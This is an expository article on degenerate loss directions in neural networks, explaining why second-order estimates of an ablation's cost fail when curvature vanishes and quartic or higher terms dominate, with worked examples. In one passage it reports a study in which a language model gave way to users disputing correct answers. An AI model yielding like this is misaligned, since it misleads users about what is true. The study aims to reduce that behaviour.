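# Degenerate loss directions: when the quadratic term vanishes and higher-order terms set the cost of an ablation

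## Ablation and the second-order prediction of its cost

A degenerate direction is a way of changing a neural network's weights along which the loss has no curvature at the trained weights. The weights are the adjustable numbers that determine what the network computes, and the loss measures how badly the network does on a set of data. Interpretability researchers study how trained networks produce their outputs, often by removing part of a network and measuring how much the loss rises. Testing every candidate part this way takes a lot of compute, so researchers often estimate the rise from the curvature of the loss at the trained weights. In a degenerate direction that estimate is zero, however much the loss changes farther from those weights.

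### Ablation as a displacement

The N weights of a network form a list θ, which is a point in N-dimensional space. Any change to the weights is a step from θ to another point θ + δ, where δ is the displacement. An ablation removes a component c, so its displacement is δ = −c. When the component is a single weight, δ has minus that weight's value in its position and zeros everywhere else. Silencing a neuron is also such a step, because setting its outgoing weights to zero has the same effect as setting its output to zero.

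Components need not correspond to single weights or neurons. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights θ of a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters into vectors that sum to θ. They optimised the split so that, on any one input, most of the vectors can be fully or partly ablated without changing the output much. Partly ablating a component c means removing a fraction t of it, which gives the weights θ − tc, a point on the straight line between the intact network and the fully ablated one.

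The length of δ alone is a poor guide to what an ablation does. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) zeroed 1,000 of the roughly eight billion weights in the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They chose weights whose removal should make the model less ready to give way when a user disputes a correct answer. On held-out questions, the rate at which the model gave way fell from 57.4% to 37.5%. When they zeroed a different 1,000 weights, drawn from the same matrices and matched for magnitude, the rate stayed at 57.4%. The two displacements have nearly the same length but different directions, so a useful estimate of cost has to take direction into account.

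### The quadratic prediction

The standard tool is the Taylor expansion, which rewrites the loss L near θ as a sum of terms in rising powers of δ:

L(θ + δ) = L(θ) + gᵀδ + ½ δᵀHδ + R

The gradient g lists the N slopes of the loss, one per weight. The Hessian H is an N × N table of second derivatives, in which the entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope along weight i changes as weight j changes. R is the sum of all terms with three or more factors of δ. Doubling δ doubles the gradient term, quadruples the quadratic term, and multiplies each term in R by eight or more.

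At a minimum of the loss the gradient term drops out. If any slope were not zero, a small enough step downhill along that weight would lower the loss, and θ would not be a minimum. The same reasoning rules out negative curvature, so δᵀHδ cannot fall below zero in any direction. What remains is ½ δᵀHδ + R, and dropping R leaves the quadratic prediction:

L(θ + δ) − L(θ) ≈ ½ δᵀHδ

Methods that need less computation keep only the gradient term, which is zero at a minimum of the loss in question, so they predict no change in loss there. Attribution methods that take gradients of a network's outputs have a related weakness. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025), which used such attributions to split up the weights of small networks, notes that they become unreliable where gradients get small, for instance when a softmax (the function that turns scores into probabilities) saturates.

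The quadratic prediction entered neural network research through pruning, the practice of deleting weights to make a network smaller. In *Optimal Brain Damage*, Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1989) ranked weights by saliency, which is half the weight's squared value times the second derivative of the loss with respect to that weight. This is the quadratic prediction for removing that weight alone. To predict the increase in loss from removing many weights, they added up the saliencies, which ignores the off-diagonal entries of H. They tested the sum on a network that read handwritten digits and had 2,578 free parameters. Prediction and measurement agreed until they had deleted about 800 parameters, roughly 30%, and then diverged. Le Cun and colleagues attributed the divergence to both the missing off-diagonal entries and the terms in R, which matter more once the larger weights are deleted, but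 their experiment does not separate the two causes.

The off-diagonal entries turned out to matter. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) kept the whole matrix, though they also dropped R. They reported that the Hessian was strongly non-diagonal in every problem they studied. In a nine-weight network trained on the exclusive-or function, the diagonal method deleted an essential weight, which retraining could not make up for, while the full-matrix method chose one the network could spare.

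### Curvature in a two-weight network

A small example shows the effect of the Hessian's off-diagonal entries. A network with output w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is trained with mean squared error on two examples, input (1, 2) with target −1 and input (2, 1) with target 1. The weights θ = (1, −1) fit both examples exactly, so the loss is zero and θ is a minimum. The Hessian there has rows (5, 4) and (4, 5).

An eigenvector of H is a direction that H stretches without turning. Its eigenvalue is the stretching factor, which is also the curvature of the loss in that direction. This Hessian has eigenvectors along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues 9 and 1. A step of length s along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ raises the loss by ½λs², so a step of length 1 raises it by 4.5 along (1, 1) and by 0.5 along (1, −1). For any other displacement, the increase is the sum of the increases from its components along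 the eigenvectors.

Removing w₁ alone gives δ = (−1, 0). Half of its squared length lies along each eigenvector, so the cost is ½(9 × ½ + 1 × ½) = 2.5. Removing w₂ alone costs the same. The diagonal method adds these costs and predicts 5 for removing both. But removing both gives δ = (−1, 1), which has squared length 2 and lies entirely along the eigenvector with eigenvalue 1. The full prediction is therefore ½ × 1 × 2 = 1, which is less than the cost of removing either weight alone. This matches a direct calculation. With both weights removed, the network outputs 0 on each example and misses each target by 1, so the mean squared error is 1.

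If the data are instead the inputs (1, 1) and (2, 2), both with target 0, the weights (1, −1) still fit perfectly. The Hessian has the rows (5, 5) and (5, 5), and its eigenvalues are 10 and 0. The loss is flat along (1, −1), meaning that its curvature in that direction is zero. The direction is also free, because the two components of each input are equal, so the changes cancel and the loss stays at zero however far the weights move along it. The output of this network is linear in the weights, so R vanishes, the quadratic prediction is exact at any distance, and a flat direction is always free. Networks with several layers multiply weights by one another and pass the results through nonlinear functions, so showing that a flat direction is free requires a separate argument.

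### A loss with its minimum at the weights under study

The quadratic prediction assumes that θ is at a minimum, but the networks people want to interpret usually aren't, because training stops when the budget runs out. *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Bushnaq, Mendel et al., 2024) cites a transformer trained on modular addition in which removing some parts lowers the loss, which could not happen at a global minimum.

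A second objection to the training loss is that, unless a network has reached the best possible loss on its data, another network can compute a different function and have the same average loss. Suppose an ablation improves the outputs on half the inputs and worsens them on the other half by the same amount. The training loss does not change, even though the component affected the outputs.

Their replacement is the behavioural loss, which compares the changed network with the original one and leaves the targets out altogether. With f(x; θ) for the output on input x, and a dataset of n inputs, it is

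B(δ) = (1/n) Σₓ ‖f(x; θ + δ) − f(x; θ)‖²

B is never negative and B(0) = 0, so the original weights are a minimum of B and the gradient term is exactly zero, whether or not training had converged. B is zero at another point only if the network there gives the original output on every input in the dataset. B serves only to measure the effect of changing the weights, not to train the network. Bushnaq and colleagues call the squared distance an arbitrary choice and suggest that the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, may suit language models better.

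Hassibi and Stork used a similar idea in earlier work on pruning, where they justified one of their approximations by imagining a "teaching signal" that would hold the network near its current minimum. A drawback is that B rises whether an ablation corrects the network's mistakes or introduces new ones, so it measures how much a component contributes to behaviour but not whether that contribution is good.

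### The Hessian as a sum over output gradients

For squared error, the Hessian of the behavioural loss has a simple form. Write J(x) for the table of first derivatives of the outputs on input x with respect to the weights; its rows are the output gradients. A small displacement changes the output by J(x)δ plus terms of second and higher order in δ. Squaring the change gives ‖J(x)δ‖² plus terms of third and higher order. Averaging over the data and matching the second-order part with ½ δᵀHδ gives

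½ δᵀHδ = (1/n) Σₓ ‖J(x)δ‖²,  so  H = (2/n) Σₓ J(x)ᵀJ(x)

Bushnaq and colleagues give the factor in H as 1/n. Differentiating their formula gives 2/n, but the factor does not affect which directions are flat. In the two-weight network, the output gradient is the input, and the inputs (1, 2) and (2, 1) reproduce the rows of H, (5, 4) and (4, 5).

Unlike the Hessian of an ordinary squared-error training loss, H contains no second derivatives of the outputs. *New insights and perspectives on the natural gradient method* (2014) writes the training-loss Hessian as the sum of a part built from output gradients, as above, and a part that multiplies each output's second derivatives by its residual, the gap between target and output. Pruning methods commonly drop the residual part as an approximation. Under the behavioural loss, this part is exactly zero at θ, because the target is the network's own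 output.

The curvature δᵀHδ is a sum of squares, so it is zero exactly when J(x)δ = 0 for every input x in the dataset. Moving along δ then changes no output on those inputs to first order. The outputs may still change to second order, in which case B initially grows as the fourth power of the distance, because it is an average of squares.

If the behavioural loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence instead of squared error, its Hessian at θ is the Fisher matrix, which is the average outer product of the gradients of the model's log-probabilities, with outputs sampled from the model. This matrix is too big to compute for large networks. *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature* (Martens and Grosse, 2015) introduced K-FAC, which approximates each layer's block of the matrix by the Kronecker product of two small matrices. One is the average outer product of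 the activations entering the layer, and the other is the average outer product of the gradients backpropagated to its output.

### How far the prediction reaches

The analysis so far describes the loss close to θ, but an ablation moves the parameters far from it. Laurent, Ballas and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning*, warn that first- and second-order models of the loss are "extremely likely to be wrong" when the displacement is large. On three image classifiers, they compared pruning in a single step with pruning in up to 140 smaller steps, recomputing the model of the loss before each one. Using more steps drastically reduced the increase in loss. Smaller displacements probably explain only part of this improvement, because recomputing the model also captures interactions between weights that their diagonal curvature matrix left out.

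There is also evidence that a quadratic approximation can hold over a long stretch of training. In *A Defense of the Quadratic Model*, Meterez, Nair and colleagues (2026) took checkpoints of a language model with 150 million parameters, replaced the loss at each checkpoint with a quadratic approximation, and continued training on the approximation. Late in training, the result matched the real run for up to 10% of the run's total length, but early in training it failed almost immediately. The late-training result may not extend to ablation. An optimiser takes many small steps, each responding to the slope of the loss at the current point, whereas an ablation is a single jump in a direction that training had no reason to take, with a length fixed by the ablated component.

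An error in R matters least where the curvature is high, because the quadratic term already predicts a large increase in loss. Where the curvature is close to zero, R is nearly the whole increase, and the quadratic prediction omits it. This case arises in practice: in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) removed low-curvature weight components from a language model with seven billion parameters. Predicting the loss increase in such cases requires knowing how the loss changes between θ and θ + δ when δᵀHδ is close to zero but δ is as large as the component it removes.

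## How a loss with no curvature can still rise

Zero curvature at the trained weights means only that the second derivative of the loss is zero at that point, so the loss can still rise away from it. For a single weight w, the losses w², w⁴ and the constant 0 all have a minimum at w = 0, where their second derivatives are 2, 0 and 0. The quadratic prediction is exact for w² and for the constant. For w⁴ it is 0 at every distance, but the actual loss is 1 at w = 1 and 16 at w = 2, where w² is only 4.

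### The order of vanishing

The same comparison works along any direction δ in weight space. Moving from the trained weights θ to θ + tδ changes the loss by an amount that can be written as a sum of powers of t. The order of vanishing is the exponent of the first power whose coefficient is not zero. It is 2 for w² and 4 for w⁴. In a free direction every coefficient is zero, so the order counts as infinite. The order determines how quickly the change in loss shrinks as the displacement shrinks. Halving a small displacement divides the change in loss by about 4 at order 2 and by about 16 at order 4.

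Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead Directions*, works with half of this exponent and gives a simple model in which that half can be any positive whole number k. The model is a normal distribution with mean θᵏ and variance 1, and the data come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and the same variance. The Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two is exactly θ²ᵏ/2, so the order of vanishing at θ = 0 is 2k. The model can produce the same distributions with k = 1 as with k = 3, but the order rises from 2 to 6. The order therefore depends on how the weights enter the model, even when the set of possible outputs stays the same.

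At a minimum of a smooth loss, the order is always even. Suppose the first non-zero term were at³. Close to t = 0 it would outweigh all later terms, and because t³ changes sign with t, the loss would drop below its minimum on one side. The same would happen with any other odd power. An even power with a negative coefficient would lower the loss on both sides, so the leading coefficient must be positive.

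Smoothness matters here because many networks use the ReLU, which passes positive inputs through unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so it has a kink at zero. Davis, Drusvyatskiy and Jiang (2024), in *Gradient descent with adaptive stepsize converges (nearly) linearly under fourth-order growth*, discuss a case in which several ReLU neurons are fitted together to the output of one, on normally distributed inputs, and the loss grows only as the cube of the distance from a solution.

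A two-neuron example shows why the loss can grow as a cube. Each neuron has half the weight vector of the single neuron they imitate together. One is then shifted by tu and the other by −tu, where u is orthogonal to that vector. On most inputs, both neurons stay on the same side of the kink and their changes cancel, but on inputs close to the kink they may not. The share of these inputs and the output error on them are both proportional to |t|, so the mean squared error grows as |t|³. If a finite dataset has no input exactly at the kink, the loss stays at exactly zero for small |t| and rises only once an input crosses the kink.

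### Why the fourth power comes next

For the behavioural loss B, the order follows from how the outputs change. Write D²f[δ,δ] for the second derivative of the outputs along δ, a vector with one entry per output. Like the table of output gradients J, it depends on the input x. The Taylor expansion of the outputs is

f(x; θ + tδ) − f(x; θ) = t Jδ + ½t² D²f[δ,δ] + terms in t³ and higher

B is the average squared length of this change. With angle brackets for the average over the dataset,

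B(tδ) = t²⟨‖Jδ‖²⟩ + t³⟨Jδ · D²f[δ,δ]⟩ + terms in t⁴ and higher

The first term on the right is the quadratic prediction, which is zero only if Jδ = 0 on every input. That also removes the cubic term and every later product that contains Jδ. The lowest power left comes from squaring the second-order change:

B(tδ) = (t⁴/4)⟨‖D²f[δ,δ]‖²⟩ + terms in t⁵ and higher

Squaring doubles the exponent, so the loss skips the third power.

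For the loss to rise at order 6 or higher, D²f[δ,δ] must also vanish for every output on every input. Jδ = 0 does not generally imply these conditions, which are just as numerous, so the usual next order after 2 is 4. Exceptions come from structure in the network. For example, a network with output w₁w₂x has zero first derivatives at w₁ = w₂ = 0, so the whole Hessian of the loss is zero there. Along (1, 1), the output is t²x and its second derivative is 2x, so the formula gives B = t⁴⟨x²⟩, which is exact here. Along (1, 0), w₂ stays at zero and the output never changes, so the direction is free. The Hessian is the same for both directions, so distinguishing them requires higher derivatives of the output.

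Shirodkar proves that the exponent also doubles when B uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Let aₖtᵏ be the first non-zero term in the logarithm of the ratio between an outcome's changed and original probabilities. Probabilities sum to one at every t, so over the original distribution, the coefficients of tᵏ up to t²ᵏ⁻¹ average to zero and the coefficient of t²ᵏ averages to −½⟨aₖ²⟩. The divergence is minus the average of the log-ratio, so it starts with ½⟨aₖ²⟩t²ᵏ.

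Statistical models with more capacity than their data need behave in the same way. Davis and colleagues study, among other problems, how to recover a matrix of rank r as the product BBᵀ, where B is a matrix of adjustable weights. The loss grows quadratically away from the solutions if B has r columns, but only quartically if it has more. In the smallest example, the square of a single surplus weight b has to match a target of 0, so the squared error is b⁴. *Local linear convergence of gradient methods for overparameterized Gaussian mixtures* (2026) covers fitting a mixture of several bell curves, with fixed proportions, to a single bell curve. If the centres move without changing their weighted mean, the curvature is zero and the loss rises with the fourth power of the distance moved. For example, moving two equal halves of the mixture to +t and −t keeps the mean the same and changes the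 variance by t².

The same effect occurs in mechanical structures. *Higher Order Rigidity and Energy* (Gortler, Holmes-Cerfon and Theran, 2025) studies frameworks of stiff bars connected at joints, with an energy that rises when a bar changes length. If two bars of length 1 lie in a straight line, with their outer ends pinned in place and a joint between them, pushing the joint 0.1 along the line changes each length by 0.1. Pushing it 0.1 sideways changes each length by only about 0.005, because the change is about half the square of the push. If the energy is the sum of the squared length changes, it grows as the fourth power of a sideways push. The structure therefore feels loose at first and then stiffens, even though the joint cannot move without changing the bars' lengths.

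### Cubic terms that mix flat and curved directions

The argument against odd powers applies to one straight line at a time. In several dimensions, a cubic term can combine a flat direction with a curved one, and such terms can be present at a minimum. Anandkumar and Ge (2016) give the example x²y + y² in *Efficient approaches for escaping higher order saddle points in non-convex optimization*. At the origin, this function has zero curvature along x and positive curvature along y. It is constant on the x-axis and rises at first along every other straight line. However, the origin is not a minimum, because the function equals −x⁴/4 on the curve y = −x²/2. Although x²y is cubic, both it and y² are about as large as x⁴ when y is about as large as x².

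A behavioural loss cannot be negative, so at the original weights its quartic terms must be large enough to offset any mixed cubic term. The mixed term can still considerably change how much an ablation raises the loss. For example, x⁴ + 10(y − x²)², which Davis and colleagues use for another purpose, expands to 10y² − 20x²y + 11x⁴. It is the behavioural loss, on a single input, of a model with outputs x² and √10(y − x²) whose original weights are x = y = 0. The quadratic prediction is 10y².

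| Displacement (x, y) | Quadratic prediction | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | 10 | 10 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 11 |
| (1, 1) | 10 | 1 |
| (1, −1) | 10 | 41 |

The last two displacements have the same predicted loss increase, but the second raises the loss 41 times as much as the first. The whole difference comes from the mixed term −20x²y, which subtracts 20 from the first and adds 20 to the second. A component chosen for ablation will rarely lie exactly in a flat direction. If it also has a modest part in curved directions, the prediction can be too high or too low.

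The cancellation follows from expanding the outputs along a bent path. Along tδ + t²ε, with Jδ = 0, the outputs change by t²(½D²f[δ,δ] + Jε) to leading order, so a suitable ε can cancel part of the second-order change that the straight step tδ produces. In the example, bending the path along y = x² reduces the rise in the loss from 11x⁴ to x⁴. Davis and colleagues call this parabola a ravine, meaning a surface that starts out along the flat directions and from which the function rises at least quadratically to either side. They prove that every smooth function has a ravine at a minimum.

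Gortler and colleagues define a framework's order by how fast its energy grows in all directions at once, because checking only straight lines can miss a curved path along which the energy grows more slowly. They prove that if no bend cancels the second-order length changes, the framework is rigid and has the next order after the quadratic one. Their proof uses a new fourth-derivative test for points where the second-derivative test fails.

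Huang, Ostrow and colleagues (2026), in *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation*, use bent paths to move through weight space without changing what a network does. They note that even a step along an eigenvector with eigenvalue zero can change the loss through higher-order terms. Their method therefore takes a small step within the nearly flat directions, runs a few steps of gradient descent on half the behavioural loss to bring the loss back down, and recomputes the flat directions whenever the loss exceeds a threshold. On an image classifier with 22 million parameters, they changed the weights by only 1.3% of their norm and lost less than 1% of top-1 accuracy on ImageNet, a standard image dataset. By their similarity measure, the resulting network's internal representations were further from the original network's than an untrained network's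 were. An ablation has no such corrections, so a low loss at the end of a corrected path is no evidence that a straight step of the same length would also keep the loss low.

### The training loss away from a perfect fit

The derivation of quartic growth relies on the behavioural loss. With the ordinary training loss, Jδ = 0 does not guarantee zero curvature. Let r be the output minus the target on a given input, and let the training loss L be the average of ‖r‖². If Jδ = 0, the output changes by ½t²D²f[δ,δ], and

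L(θ + tδ) − L(θ) = t²⟨r · D²f[δ,δ]⟩ + terms in t³ and higher

This second-order term is the residual part of the Hessian. *The Geometry of Grokking* (2025) shows in a lemma that it is zero where the network fits every target exactly. Elsewhere it can be positive or negative, and it is zero only if the contributions from different inputs and outputs happen to cancel.

*Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (2026) illustrates this with the loss (x² + y² − 1)², which is the squared error of a model with output x² + y² and target 1. At the minimum (1, 0), the curvature along y is zero, and a step of length t along y raises the loss by t⁴. At (1.1, 0), the residual r is 0.21 and the curvature along y is 0.84. At (0.9, 0), the residual is −0.19 and the curvature is −0.76, so a small step along y lowers the loss. The step changes the output by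 t² at all three points, so the behavioural loss is always t⁴.

Whether a direction counts as flat can therefore depend on which matrix a researcher computes. Meterez and colleagues left the residual part out of their quadratic approximation because negative curvature would have let the approximate loss fall without limit. A direction with Jδ = 0 is flat in their matrix but may be curved in the full Hessian. A direction can also be curved in their matrix but flat in the full Hessian, when a negative residual part cancels a positive ⟨‖Jδ‖²⟩.

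### The crossover size

Measured curvature is rarely exactly zero. Bushnaq and colleagues illustrate the more common case with a loss that has one weight and a small constant c:

L(w) = c²w² + w⁴

They use it to show that the volume of low-loss weights scales differently at different loss levels. It also shows when a quadratic prediction stops working. With c = 0.1, the prediction is 0.01w².

| Displacement w | Quadratic prediction | Quartic term | Actual loss | Actual ÷ predicted |
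|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.000001 | 0.00000001 | 0.00000101 | 1.01 |
| 0.1 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 1 | 1.01 | 101 |

At displacement 0.01 the prediction is about 1% too low, an error most experiments would not detect. At displacement 1 it is too low by a factor of 101. Dividing the actual loss by the prediction gives the ratio in general:

(c²w² + w⁴) / c²w² = 1 + (w/c)²

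The two terms are equal at the crossover size, w = c, and the quartic term is larger beyond it. The error, as a multiple of the quadratic prediction, grows with the square of the displacement. For a loss at² + bt⁴ along some direction, the crossover is at t = √(a/b). If δ removes a whole component, t is the fraction removed, so a crossover well below 1 means that the quadratic prediction misses most of the loss increase from the full ablation. As the curvature goes to zero, so do the crossover size and the range in which the prediction is useful.

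A network's loss usually also has the cubic term ⟨Jδ · D²f[δ,δ]⟩t³, which this one-weight loss lacks. For a single input, when tJδ and ½t²D²f[δ,δ] have equal length, the actual loss depends on the angle between them. It is twice the prediction if they are at right angles, as in the table, and four times the prediction if they point the same way. If they point in opposite directions, they cancel and the loss is zero, apart from higher-order terms. A crossover size calculated from the quadratic and quartic terms alone is therefore only a rough guide.

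There is some direct evidence of a crossover in language models. In *Isotropic Curvature Model for Understanding Deep Learning Optimization*, Su (2025) changed weight matrices of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, in 100 random directions and subtracted the gradient term from the resulting change in loss. For small changes in a layer's output, the remainder was proportional to the square of the change's length. Once that length reached about 3, the remainder grew faster, typically with an exponent of around 2.2. Su notes that the growth must eventually level off, because the loss settles near that of a random predictor.

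An exponent of 2.2 is far below 4, but it does not measure an order of vanishing, because a random direction almost always has some curvature and Su averaged over many directions and inputs. The experiment supports the narrower claim that the quadratic approximation holds up to a certain size of change and then underestimates the loss.

### Ablations and gradient steps on this scale

Training rarely exposes this problem because each step is short. Most transformers train with AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each weight's update and also shrinks the weights a little at every step (weight decay). *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization* (2026) estimates the step size once the length of a weight matrix has settled. In the standard regime, each step turns the matrix by about √(2 × learning rate × weight decay) radians. With a learning rate of 0.0003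 and a weight decay of 0.1, this is about 0.0077 radians, so the step is roughly 0.8% of the matrix's length.

Removing the whole matrix is a displacement of 100% of its length, about 130 times as long as the gradient step. In the one-weight loss, the ratio of the quartic to the quadratic term is (w/c)², so removing the matrix makes that ratio about 17,000 times larger than the step does. Removing a component with a tenth of the matrix's length is a displacement of about 13 steps, which raises the ratio by a factor of about 170. These figures compare displacements along one direction. A real gradient step spreads over many directions, so its part along any one flat direction is shorter.

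Meterez and colleagues tested how much the second derivatives of the outputs matter during training. Besides their quadratic approximation, they trained on a version that replaces the network's outputs with their first-order expansion but leaves the loss function unchanged, which keeps Jδ and drops D²f[δ,δ]. Starting 70% of the way through a run with batch size 1, this version reproduced the real fall in loss to within 10% for a further 4.5% of the run, compared with 1.0% for the quadratic approximation. The terms that produce quartic growth therefore made little difference to the loss over that stretch. When started at 10% or 20% of the run, both versions failed almost at once.

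Ablating only a few weights does not ensure a safely small displacement. Shapira and colleagues, who zeroed 1,000 of about eight billion weights, point out that sparsity limits how many coordinates change but does not guarantee that the higher-order terms are small. Each ablated weight moves all the way to zero, a distance unrelated to the crossover size in its direction.

The distance also depends on the value that replaces the component. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (2026) analyses replacing a neuron's output with a constant and bounds the error of the quadratic estimate by a term that grows with the cube of the displacement. The mean squared displacement is the variance of the neuron's output plus the squared distance between the constant and the output's mean. For a neuron with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.5, replacing the output with its mean gives a mean squared displacement of 0.25,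 while setting it to zero gives 4.25, which is 17 times as much. The quadratic estimate is therefore most reliable when the neuron's output varies little and the replacement is close to its mean.

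## Curved sets of minima and true singularities

A loss can grow as the fourth power of distance along a straight line for two reasons. The line may be leaving a curved set of minima, on which the loss stays at zero. Or there may be no such set in that direction, so that every path starting that way raises the loss.

The functions (x − y²)² and x² + y⁴ illustrate the difference. Both have a minimum at the origin, with curvature 2 along x and 0 along y. Both also equal y⁴ on the y-axis, so they can't be distinguished by measurements on that axis. But (x − y²)² is zero on the whole parabola x = y², while x² + y⁴ is zero only at the origin.

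At (0, 0.1) both functions equal 0.0001. The nearest minimum of (x − y²)² is about 0.01 away, on the parabola, and an ordinary curvature of 2 produces this loss at that distance. The growth along the y-axis looks quartic only because the distance from the axis to the parabola is about y². The nearest minimum of x² + y⁴ is the origin, 0.1 away, so this function does rise more slowly than a quadratic along the y-axis.

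In *Fast convergence to non-isolated minima*, Rebjock and Boumal (2023) prove that, for losses with continuous second derivatives, the loss near a minimum grows at least as the square of the distance to the set of minima exactly when the Morse–Bott property holds there. This property means that the minima form a smooth surface, curve or single point, and that every flat direction is tangent to it. The function (x − y²)² meets both conditions, and x² + y⁴ meets neither.

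### Two weights that multiply

The simplest network with a curved set of minima has two weights in a row, so its output on input x is abx. With input 1 and target 1, the squared error is

L(a, b) = (ab − 1)²

The loss is zero wherever ab = 1. Doubling a and halving b moves the weights along this curve without changing what the network computes, so the move is a reparametrisation. *Unique Properties of Flat Minima in Deep Networks* (2020) describes the same structure in longer chains, where the minima are all the weights with a given product.

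At (1, 1) the output ab has gradient (1, 1), so the Hessian of the loss has rows (2, 2) and (2, 2), and the curvature is zero along (1, −1). Moving to (1 + t, 1 − t) changes the output from 1 to 1 − t², which raises the loss by t⁴. The curve (1 + t, 1/(1 + t)) starts in the same direction but keeps the output at 1, so the loss doesn't change. At t = 0.5, the straight step ends at (1.5, 0.5) and raises the loss by 0.0625, while the curve passes through (1.5, 0.667).

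The quartic term is largest where the curve of minima bends sharply and the loss rises steeply on either side of it. After a step of length s along the tangent, the gap to the curve is about κs²/2, where κ is one over the radius of the circle that best fits the curve at that point. If the loss has curvature h across the curve, that gap raises the loss by about ½h(κs²/2)², or hκ²s⁴/8. At (1, 1), h is 4 and κ is 1/√2, which gives s⁴/4. The step (t, −t) has length √2·t, so this equals t⁴, which matches the direct calculation.

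Zhao, Dehmamy and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry*, show that if two minima on the same curve are a short distance ℓ apart, the straight line between them stays within about κℓ²/8 of the curve, where κ is the curve's curvature. They also prove that when the minima are far apart, the loss along the line can be arbitrarily large, both in the two-weight network and in any network whose last hidden layer uses an activation that scales with its input, such as the leaky ReLU. For example, in the two-weight network, (10, 0.1) and (0.1, 10) both fit the target exactly, but their midpoint (5.05, 5.05) has a loss of about 600.

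### Removing the flat part of the weights

Suppose an ablation removes the weight vector's component along the zero-curvature direction because the quadratic term predicts no change in loss. At (1, 1) this does nothing, because (1, 1) has no component along (1, −1). At the unbalanced solution (2, ½), which computes the same function, the ablation changes the weights.

The gradient of the output there is (½, 2), so the flat direction is (2, −½). The weight vector's component along it is

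(2 × 2 − ½ × ½) / (2² + ½²) × (2, −½) ≈ 0.882 × (2, −½) ≈ (1.765, −0.441)

Removing this component leaves about (0.235, 0.941). The output falls from 1 to 0.221, and the loss rises to 0.61.

| Component removed | Weights left | Quadratic prediction | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat part | (0.235, 0.941) | 0 | 0.61 |
| Curved part | (1.765, −0.441) | 4 | 3.16 |
| Both | (0, 0) | 4 | 1 |

The ablation predicted to do no damage does 61% as much damage as deleting both weights. The predictions for the other two ablations are too high, and the one for deleting both weights is four times the actual damage.

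For any solution with ab = 1, removing the part of the weights along the flat direction raises the loss by ((a² − b²)/(a² + b²))⁴, which is 0.03 at (1.25, 0.8) and 0.97 at (4, ¼). All these networks compute the same function, so the difference comes from how the product is split between a and b. The split also determines the curvature across the curve of minima, which is 2(a² + b²) and has no upper limit. *Does SGD Seek Flatness or Sharpness?* (2026) shows that deep linear networks likewise have global minima of arbitrarily high curvature.

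Training can favour balanced solutions. *Informative Fisher Modes in Neural Networks* (2026) analyses how a penalty on the squared length of the weights breaks some symmetries and gives curvature to directions that would otherwise be flat. At a minimum of the loss plus such a penalty, the weight vector has no component along any exact symmetry direction, because otherwise moving along the symmetry would shorten the weights without changing the loss. Networks trained without the penalty, or stopped early, may not have reached this state.

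The penalty also does not make the quadratic prediction reliable when an ablation removes only some of the weights. At (1, 1), the component (1, 0) is the sum of a curved half, (½, ½), and a flat half, (½, −½). Removing the flat half leaves (0.5, 1.5) and raises the loss by 0.0625, although the quadratic prediction is again zero.

### Reparametrisations with many weights

In a two-layer linear network with output W₂W₁x, the weights W₁ and W₂ are matrices, and inserting any invertible matrix and its inverse between them leaves the output unchanged. *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* lists the resulting flat directions. With N hidden units, each N × N matrix A gives one, in which W₁ changes by AW₁ and W₂ by −W₂A. Multiplying out a straight step of size t gives

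W₂(I − tA)(I + tA)W₁ = W₂W₁ − t²W₂A²W₁

The behavioural loss is therefore exactly t⁴⟨‖W₂A²W₁x‖²⟩. Rescaling a single hidden unit corresponds to an A whose only nonzero entry is a 1 on the diagonal. Then A² = A, and the loss grows quartically if the unit contributes to the output. If the only nonzero entry is a 1 off the diagonal, A² = 0 and the loss stays at zero. This change adds a multiple of one unit's incoming weights to another's and compensates in the outgoing weights. The Hessian is zero along both kinds of symmetry direction.

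A ReLU between the layers preserves only the N rescalings exactly and gives the other directions a small curvature. The same paper studies a three-layer network with 410,880 weights, trained to classify small images. Without its ReLUs, 383,232 directions leave the function unchanged for every input, but with them only 256 exact rescalings remain, one per hidden unit.

Attention, the operation a transformer uses to combine information from different positions in a text, also has this structure. Zhao and colleagues point out that its query and key matrices multiply each other directly to give the scores that determine how much weight each position gets. Multiplying a head's keys by 1 + t and its queries by 1 − t scales every score by 1 − t². The scores shrink by 1% at t = 0.1 and are all zero at t = 1, where the head gives every position equal weight. Dividing the queries by 1 + t, rather than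 multiplying them by 1 − t, would preserve the scores.

*Quotient Geometry, Effective Curvature, and Implicit Bias in Simple Shallow Neural Networks* (2026) proposes measuring curvature only after merging all weight settings related by a symmetry into a single point. For (ab − 1)², this leaves one variable, p = ab, and the loss (p − 1)², which has no flat direction. The merged space describes the function more cleanly, but using it does not reduce how much an ablation raises the loss, because ablation subtracts a vector from a and b themselves.

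### The splitting lemma

A result due to the mathematician René Thom separates the two causes of quartic growth. The splitting lemma concerns smooth changes of coordinates, which may stretch and bend the grid but not tear or fold it. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, use a version for local minima. After a suitable change of coordinates, and with its minimum value set to zero, the loss near the minimum is

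‖u‖² + Res(v)

There are as many coordinates u as independent directions with non-zero curvature. The remainder Res depends only on the other coordinates, v, and its value, slope and curvature are all zero at the minimum.

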